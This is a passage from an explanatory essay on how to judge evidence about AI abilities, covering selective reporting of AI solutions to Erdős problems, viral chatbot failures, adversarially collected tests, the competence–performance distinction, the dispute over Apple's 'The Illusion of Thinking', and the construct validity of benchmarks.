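Depending on whether someone wanted to praise or belittle the system, they could truthfully report either that 63 of the 200 answers with a clear verdict were correct (31.5%) or that it produced 5 new solutions out of 700. Most of the 50 answers that were correct but missed the point relied on flawed or ambiguous wording. Three of the five new solutions settled only part of a problem, and the team's own experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper.

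These figures are not final. The number of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team found more of them in older papers, and Quanta Magazine later reported four. The system may also have solved a few problems that nobody noticed, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that failed the automatic checker.

Feng and colleagues add that claims about AI "accelerating science" often rest on similarly one-sided evidence. People describe the cases in which AI reached a result faster than a human would have, but leave out the hours experts spent checking wrong answers or searching old papers to find out whether a right answer was new. In this project, the literature search took the most work.

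#### What announcements leave out

By August 2026 the reported successes were much more impressive, but the number of attempts was still missing. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection". Willison (2026), in a post on that paper, noted that the company had put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, confirming that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

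OpenAI's ten proofs are equally correct whether it tried 12 problems or 1,000, but the number matters to a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a similar problem. The mathematician should expect the model to solve it if OpenAI tried 12, and should expect to waste $2,000 if it tried 1,000.

Later that month Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that most of the public evidence about AI and research mathematics had not come from controlled conditions. Besides the tendency to announce only successes, he listed four things that announcements often leave out:

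- the number of attempts
- the amount of help from people
- the computing cost
- how far the solution already existed in earlier work.

Omitting any of these can make a success look more impressive than it is, and only the first is strictly a matter of selection. Barreto and Price, for example, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to word their requests to make the problem seem easier. A reader who sees only the final proof can't tell how much of that skill was needed to get it.

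#### A test with a fixed denominator

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, designed a test to avoid these gaps. Their paper *FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

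Each system got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The systems worked without human help and had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 conjectures, or 3%. The other four systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

The test gives only a rough success rate. If the 68 problems were a random sample of such problems, two successes would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The scores alone are also fairly weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra was the best of the five systems. If all five were equally good and each of the two problems was solved by exactly one system, GPT-6 Astra would have solved both by chance 1 time in 25.

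Adamczewski and Bloom also show how much a result can change when testers keep trying. They made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with bigger budgets, and reported them separately. The model resolved five of the conjectures at least once, including three it had not resolved in the main test, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. One of the three additional results disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The researchers also reported 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, all of which failed. An announcement of only the five solutions would have been true and remarkable, but it would have left out those failures.

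The repeated attempts also show that the model did not have a 3% chance of resolving each problem. It resolved one of the two original conjectures in all six completed attempts and the other in all four. The arithmetic at the start of this section treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but here the chance was high on a few problems and low on most. Trying 100 different problems is therefore more likely to produce a success than trying one hard problem 100 times.

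The 3% figure soon went out of date as a guide to what AI could do. OpenAI released hundreds of new results on 6 October, and by 29 October Epoch AI's web page tracking the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts, so the 25% is not directly comparable with the 3%.

OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems its model attempted for the October release, despite Marcus's complaint that it had disclosed nothing about failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, treat these groups as results on 372 problems, of which OpenAI described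 63% as fully solved. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. About 156 results, or 4% of the problems attempted, came with a complete Lean proof.

The disclosure has gaps. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results. It also said that the most celebrated one, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure, so readers can't judge from the overall rate how hard that result was to get.

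### Why a low success rate does not undo a success

These failures don't mean that the successes were luck. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among any given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The company said it had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

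Even if the collection contained 600 problems and the model failed on 599 of them, the counterexample would be just as correct. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human version to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

Many attempts can weaken an existence claim when a lucky guess would look the same as a real success. A program that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, so one correct answer picked from 100 guesses is no evidence of ability. Random guessing would almost never produce a long proof that uses ideas from a distant branch of mathematics and survives expert checking, so many attempts do little to weaken a claim based on such a proof.

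Failed attempts matter for claims about cost and reliability. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of their problems at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. They consider that modest for an important open problem. A tool that fails 97% of the time can still be worth having if a computer can recognise the successes, but it would be useless to someone who had to check every answer by hand.

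A low average success rate also doesn't firmly limit what a later model can do. Early in 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". That probably seemed safe, since most successes at the time were on obscure problems, as Tao had pointed out, but it was out of date by May. Bloom had criticised using his website as a measure of AI progress because so many of its problems were obscure, but he and Adamczewski describe the unit distance result and two later ones as "a watershed moment".

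### Viral failures

The same arithmetic applies to embarrassing mistakes, but the number of attempts is often far larger. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of it recommending putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied on the company's blog at the end of the month. She acknowledged that some of the answers were wrong, but wrote that other screenshots were fake and that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshot spread. She also wrote that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview.

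Google's figure counts violations of a content policy, which covers such things as dangerous or obscene material, rather than errors. An AI Overview can be completely wrong without breaking that policy, for example by giving the wrong year for a battle. The figure therefore did not show that the feature was accurate, just as the screenshots did not show that it was usually wrong.

Even a very low error rate would have produced many screenshots of mistakes. If a service answers a billion queries and gets one in a million wrong, its users can share 1,000 genuine mistakes. A reader who sees ten of them learns almost nothing about the error rate, because users would have at least ten to share whether the service got one query in a million wrong or one in ten. The screenshots were good evidence for the narrower claim that Google had released a feature that could give absurd advice, which may be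 all a company needs to know when deciding what to fix.

Wunderlich measured the failure rate for the car wash question, a viral AI failure of 2026. Nearly every major model failed the test, so the screenshots showed a common failure rather than rare errors picked from many correct answers.

But the question had already been selected before the test. People ask chatbots countless everyday questions, and this one became famous because models failed it. Wunderlich's test shows that models often failed this question, but it does not show how often they fail practical questions in general. To learn that, a tester would have to choose questions without regard to how the models answered them.

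### Tests made of failures

Researchers sometimes select failures on purpose. In an *adversarially collected* test, people write questions while watching how a particular model answers, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Such tests help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman argues that the scores are meaningless as measures of a model's overall ability.

Suppose model A answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly. Writers try 5,000 questions on it and keep the 100 it gets wrong. Model A scores zero on those 100 because the writers kept only questions it had missed. It would also have scored zero if it had been right 99.9% of the time and the writers had tried more questions to find 100 failures. If model A's answers vary from run to run, it may score a little above zero on a second try, because some of the original failures were bad luck.

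The test also lowers the scores of closely related models. If model B resembles A, is just as accurate on ordinary questions and shares 80 of those 100 mistakes, it scores 20%. Model C is right on only 90% of ordinary questions, but if its mistakes are unrelated to A's, it scores about 90% on the test. The test therefore ranks C first, although C is the least accurate of the three on ordinary questions.

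Bowman adds that a careful person could score zero on a test of this kind. Many disagreements between people who label language data are matters of judgement, so anyone will sometimes differ from the majority. Someone could build a test from only the questions where that person did.

Some researchers have cited scores from adversarially collected tests as though they came from ordinary tests. One group used results from such a test to support the statement that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The people who built the test had left out the cases that the target model answered correctly, so the results could show that the models sometimes mishandled negation, but not that they ignored it.

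Such a test can still be used to compare models. All the models face the same questions, so if one scores 30% and its successor scores 70%, the successor is better at those questions. The comparison is unfair to the model whose mistakes were used to choose the questions, and fairest between other models that are about equally similar to it.

*Humanity's First Exam* includes only tasks that at least one model had failed, yet GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly all of them right on a single try. A score can be well above zero when the tasks aren't selected against one particular model. Because these tasks were selected for being hard for models in general, a high score is informative, but a low score needs more careful interpretation, especially for a model whose own failures helped determine which tasks were included.

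Bloom's 68 conjectures involve a milder selection of the same kind. Hobbyists and companies had been putting Erdős problems to AI models for months before he made his list, and he could include only problems that were still open. This excluded any that older models had already solved, which pushed those models' scores towards zero. The effect was probably small, because Bloom estimates, according to Epoch AI, that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by then. If the list had included five more problems and one older model had solved them all, that model would have scored 5 out of 73, or about 7%.

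### Who selects the stories

AI companies have a reason to publicise successes. Tao writes that the industry's finances reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, and Quanta Magazine says the Erdős problems have become "a series of PR coups" for the largest technology companies. Sherwood News reports intense competition between the companies, which may help explain why a senior executive announced ten solutions before checking what his colleague had meant.

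Companies sometimes publish their failures. Feng and colleagues gave their full figures on Tao's advice, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof and shared its attempts. But companies decide when to disclose how many attempts they made, and they may be more willing to do so when the results are good. If so, the published success rates are a favourable selection.

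People outside companies also announce successes. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new AI results on his problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. They had no product to sell, but they could still hope to be first, and nobody gets credit for a failed attempt.

Critics have incentives too. Some hope to discourage harmful uses, as Bowman notes, and a columnist or academic who has argued that AI is overrated can cite each new blunder as support. There is less direct evidence of how strongly these incentives affect what critics choose to report. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested older models, but they looked at published research, where authors have to describe a method, unlike people who post screenshots.

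Journalists and ordinary users probably favour surprising results, whichever side they help. Tao observed that failures on open problems rarely go viral, while the glue and car wash answers spread widely. Nobody is surprised when a chatbot fails to solve a famous problem or correctly explains how to make pizza, so people share successes at hard tasks and failures at easy ones. If this is right, someone who follows AI through social media will see it as either brilliant or stupid, and will hear little about the ordinary cases in between. Tao did not count how often posts of each kind spread, so the size of the effect is unknown.

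Some coverage does mention the failed attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a new solution in January 2026 and stated in the same headline that most attempts still fail. A reader needs both facts to decide whether the tool is worth trying on an open problem.

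## What a failure shows

Knowing how many attempts lie behind a report helps readers recognise a fluke, but some failures aren't flukes. A model may get the same kind of task wrong nearly every time, and the person who reports this may have left nothing out. Even then, the report supports a limit claim only if the model failed because it lacks the ability that the testers wanted to measure. Models fail for other reasons too, so a reader should ask:

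1. Does the question have a right answer, and would the marking scheme accept it?
2. Did the model have room to give the answer, or did it run into an output limit?
3. Did the instructions make clear what the testers wanted?
4. If people did better, did they work under the same conditions?
5. Does the model also fail on fresh versions of the task?
6. Do newer models fail too, given how many published tests use outdated ones?

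A fresh version changes the details of a problem but keeps its structure. Instead of asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a tester might ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby office to return a rental car. A model that fails only on the famous wording has a narrow weakness, but one that fails on twenty such errands probably has trouble keeping track of what an errand is for.

Marking errors can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine puzzles and used programs to check the answers. In one puzzle, Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides, and a checker may jump only over one of the other colour. The paper's checking rule requires only that the square in the middle is not empty, so it would accept a jump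 over a checker of the same colour and could credit a model with a solution that breaks the rules.

### Competence and performance

*Competence* is an underlying ability, and *performance* is what a system does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in 1965. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the terms without assuming a human mind. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

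Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models almost always worry about the first possibility and neglect the second. They give no count of studies to support this, but the first worry is familiar. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes how people have used the distinction between performance and competence to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics, on the grounds that the models only capture patterns of usage. He thinks this dismissal may be premature.

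*Anthropocentric bias* means judging a system by human standards without a good reason for applying them. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of it:

- *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something else may have caused it.
- *Mechanistic chauvinism* is assuming that a success doesn't count if the model reached it by a different route from the one people use.

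They suspect researchers fall into these habits while trying to avoid the opposite mistake, *anthropomorphism*, or crediting models with human qualities on weak evidence.

### Obstacles that can hide an ability

An *auxiliary factor* is anything that affects performance but isn't part of the ability under test. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds in language models and cite experiments for each.

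When a model fails a test of an ability it has, the most familiar reason is that the test also demands something else. Hu and Frank measured models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they also compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires a model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from following grammatical rules.

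It is often harder to tell which demands are extra. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet.) Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which language models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet while counting.

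A second kind of obstacle is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues let one model write out more and more working before it answered, and its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions rose. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything down. In one test sentence, somebody putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model and the question stayed the same, but the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

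The remaining kind is interference from another process inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised answers and then formed a general method. For a while it had the method but still did badly on new problems, because the memorised answers interfered. The researchers could tell this only by examining the network's internals. That is feasible for a network trained on one small task but much harder for a frontier model, so interference is the hardest of these excuses to check and therefore the easiest to offer.

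### Fair comparisons with people

Comparing models with people adds another source of error, because testers may give people help that the model does not get. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the two nouns in between. People did better than the models on the difficult cases.

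However, as Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no introduction to the task. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts to give them comparable help, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original scores were accurate, but they came from people who had been trained on the task and models that had not been prepared for it, so they could not show that people were better at the grammar itself.

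A tester could also make the comparison fair by training neither side. That would measure a different ability, how well each copes with an unfamiliar task, which is also worth knowing. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair". Before treating a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability, researchers should check whether only one side faced a constraint.

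The human standard can also be unrealistically high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of defining mental abilities in human terms while exaggerating how well humans perform. For example, if a model doesn't reason because it contradicts itself in a long argument, then most people don't reason either. Measuring people on the same task, as the July study of visual puzzles did, avoids the problem.

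### Success by an unfamiliar route

Mechanistic chauvinism leads people to discount a model's successes, which can also lead them to misread its failures. Someone who expects a model to work as a human does may decide that a correct answer was a trick and that the next error shows the model's real ability.

Millière and Rathkopf use addition to show what should count as competence. A system that looks up sums in an enormous table of memorised answers isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. A system with a general method is competent, even if no human adds that way. Competence depends on how widely the method works, which testers can measure with new problems.

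One objection is that human thought is the natural yardstick for models, because it is the only clear example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point. But they reject building details specific to humans into the definition of an ability, because the definition would then settle whether a machine can have it, and no experiment could change the answer.

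### When an excuse counts

The distinction between competence and performance can be misused. If every failure can be attributed to wording or a lack of computing time, no failure could ever show that a model lacks an ability. The same excuse could be made even for a system that clearly lacks the ability, such as a pocket calculator that fails to write a sonnet.

An excuse for a model's failure should count only if it predicts that the model will succeed once the obstacle is removed. If a model failed because it ran out of space, it should succeed with more space. If it failed analogy problems because it had trouble counting, it should solve them when it can run code to do the counting. The excuse becomes somewhat more credible if the model then succeeds and less credible if it doesn't, in which case its defenders can't just replace it with another untested excuse. An excuse that fits success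 and failure equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither result is evidence for or against it.

Testers also need to remove the obstacle without doing the task for the model. Giving a student pen and paper lets them show that they can do a calculation, but giving them the answer does not. If testers try fifty prompts and report only the one that worked, that success is weak evidence that the obstacle they name caused the earlier failures.

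### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers released in June 2025, led to a dispute in which people offered several such excuses and then tested some of them. The paper tested how well reasoning models cope as problems get harder, using four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised without changing the rules. The models had to write out full solutions without running code, and simulators checked every move.

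In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player first moves the top N − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the other N − 1 back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then

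M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the solution. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

The models did well with a few disks and then collapsed. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* put accuracy below 80% with seven disks and reported almost complete failure with eight. *The Illusion of Thinking* also reported that the models wrote less working as they approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The paper concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

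#### The reply that was a joke

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which originally listed Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen argued that the failures came from the design of the experiment. Long solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if testers asked for a short program instead of a list of moves.

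The reply went viral as a refutation. The Decoder then reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he had intended "obvious satire" and realised his mistake when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about the same quality.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defended the original paper and called the reply an "error-ridden joke". The reply did contain errors, but whether a puzzle has a solution does not depend on the motives of the person who points it out, and an error in one argument doesn't make the others wrong, so each needs to be checked separately.

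#### Did the models run out of space?

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Lawsen first assumed that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks. In a corrected version, he assumed each move was written once and estimated about 10 tokens per move. On that estimate, a 64,000-token output limit leaves room for 12 disks, and eight disks need about 2,550 tokens. He acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit.

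His corrected version offered a different explanation, that models choose to stop early. Someone repeating the experiment had seen a model write that it would stop to keep the answer short. If that were the main cause, the simulators would have found lists of correct moves that ended too soon rather than illegal moves. But according to the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255.

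Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested more directly whether output limits explained the failure. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not among the models Apple tested, and kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position already reached. The model should then have succeeded if output length had been the obstacle, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Ten trials at each size give only a rough success rate, but the result counts heavily against output limits as the main explanation.

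They also let two copies of the model take turns. This setup did worse and began to struggle at four disks, because the copies often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Splitting up a task can create new difficulties even when it removes others.

#### The puzzles with no solution

Lawsen was right about the river crossings. In Apple's version, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. Apple's researchers also tested six or more pairs with that boat. No model could have passed those tests, so the failures are not evidence about the models' abilities.

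Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only puzzles that have solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, a combination that leaves very few safe moves.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution takes almost no planning. A boat for four can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one pair back, so nobody ever has to leave their own agent. This takes 197 crossings. The success does show that a model which failed at the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower could produce a correct list nearly as long, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

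The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. It explains that crossings with six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It adds that the models it tested already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. That finding still holds for those models, but it didn't extend to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little trouble with the puzzles that use a two-person boat.

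Lawsen raised a similar worry about Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may therefore have been attempting a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. If so, models should do better when the prompt asks for any valid solution, but Lawsen did not test this.

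#### Should the models have been allowed to write code?

Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, but from too few trials to give a firm rate. The program is a standard exercise that models have probably seen many times. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could work through the steps themselves, which is what Apple's researchers had tested.

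The researchers defend their choice in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test language models without tools by comparing the test to a mathematics exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so software that gives the answer would defeat the purpose. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues in comments reported by The Decoder that it makes little sense to judge AI by the language model alone, because people use AI systems that include tools.

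Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The model did make mistakes when it wrote out hundreds of moves one by one, but the same kind of model could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so it was false at the time to say that AI couldn't solve it.

Marcus moved between the two claims in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and concluded that models such as Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of becoming generally intelligent. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to handle large, tedious problems. That reply sets the standard at what a computer can do, and a language model meets it by writing and running a short program. If the standard is what a person can do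 unaided, his concession weakens his case.

#### Small errors and sudden collapse

The sudden collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks that the models had no real method. Utsho and colleagues predict that a model which truly follows an algorithm will get worse gradually, while one that relies on matching patterns will collapse. But a formula in their own paper undermines this test. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets a whole solution of L moves right with probability p^L, which falls very quickly when each extra disk doubles L.

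Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula does not fit real models well, because errors at different steps are not independent. They propose instead that tiny inaccuracies build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the rate of these inaccuracies, and q, roughly the number of plausible wrong answers at each point. When q is 2, it simplifies to

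accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table applies both formulas to the Tower of Hanoi, with p = 0.99 and r = 0.0001. These values are illustrations and do not describe any particular model.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy if moves are independent | Accuracy if errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
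| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

In both columns, the imaginary model keeps the same method and the same reliability, yet it goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing when a few disks are added. A sudden collapse is therefore little help in telling whether a model has no method or has one and makes small errors, since it is about as likely in either case.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so the fit alone doesn't prove the explanation. They also used their analysis to design prompts that reduced errors. This is better evidence because it tests what happens when part of the obstacle is removed.

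Small errors would also explain why models did no better when the prompt contained the method. A model that already knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out gains little from reading it again. The collapse is still a valid finding about models of early 2025 working without tools, and Apple's answer on output limits also still holds. But the collapse does not imply a fundamental barrier to reasoning.

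#### Newer models

In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé, who work at the Swiss university EPFL and at Apple, tried to remove the obstacle by giving models the solution method and asking for one move at a time, each in a fresh request. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got at most 8% of attempts wrong at any given step. Voting, in which software asks for the same move several times and keeps the most common answer, works well when errors are this rare and evenly spread. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with an earlier breakthrough on the puzzle using much the same approach.

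Checker Jumping, by contrast, takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers on each side, and most of them gave the models no trouble, but at a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix these errors, because the wrong answer wins the vote. They were real weaknesses at particular positions, and bad luck or the length of the task can't explain them. Different models had trouble at different positions, which suggests that the puzzle itself was not the cause.

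Pushkin and Abbé then had the models plan eight moves ahead whenever their answers disagreed, and compared plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of 50 runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at about four checkers a side, or 24 moves, but they had to give the whole solution in one answer. So the models could usually find the difficult moves when they looked further ahead, but they needed outside software to make them look.

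Models have also improved at long tasks without such software. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports how many steps of a simple task different models could carry out in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures show how much the point of failure can differ between models released within months of each other, though they can't be converted into a number of disks because the task was not the Tower of Hanoi.

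Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and still found the collapse. Once the puzzles became difficult enough, accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50 percentage points, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Those models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so their results can't show where GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would fail, or whether either would fail at eight disks.

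## What a high score or a new result shows

A high score can mislead as easily as a failure. A score of 90% on a reasoning test shows only that the model answered 90% of that test's questions correctly. Anyone who concludes that the model can reason is also assuming that the test measures reasoning and not something easier, that the answers weren't in the training data, that the score isn't the best of many versions or tries, and that the model would succeed again if someone repeated or reworded the question. For most practical purposes, the ability also has to carry over from the test to real work.

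### What the test measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. The same is true of "reasoning" and "understanding" in AI.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied the idea to the best-known benchmarks of the time. They compared them to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms hold an odd assortment of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Their examples included ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers treated as a test of visual recognition in general, and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators presented as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding.

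Raji and colleagues objected that research teams had built benchmarks for general abilities, such as seeing or understanding, from whatever tasks were easy to obtain, without a theory of what those abilities involve. They did not object to tests of narrow, practical tasks such as speech recognition, because someone can check whether such a test resembles the job.

A limited test can be evidence of a broad ability. Pollsters can estimate a country's views from a thousand people if they choose them fairly. But the tasks in GLUE weren't a fair sample of any defined range of language tasks, so a high score was good evidence about the tasks in GLUE but uncertain evidence about any others.

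Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, later examined how common such problems were. Their 29 reviewers assessed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query
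- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it should
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a lead of two or three points in a ranking may be luck.

The counts are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also didn't cover benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. A test may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, so the remaining 46.6% are unproven, not necessarily invalid.

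A test can miss part of an ability. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose questions researchers often reuse to test models. Students sit the exam without calculators, so the people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which has been difficult for language models.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they did with each other. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked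 by a language model, was a better predictor of agreement than the ability in a benchmark's name.

They also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may measure reasoning more than bias. One example question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report no other bias score when they release a model.

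Two tests could rank models in much the same order even if they measure separate abilities, because bigger and better-trained models tend to do better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this. Their results still weaken claims about specific abilities. If a model improves on a "reasoning" benchmark, it has probably improved in general, but the score is little evidence that its reasoning has improved more than its knowledge.

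### Answers in the training data

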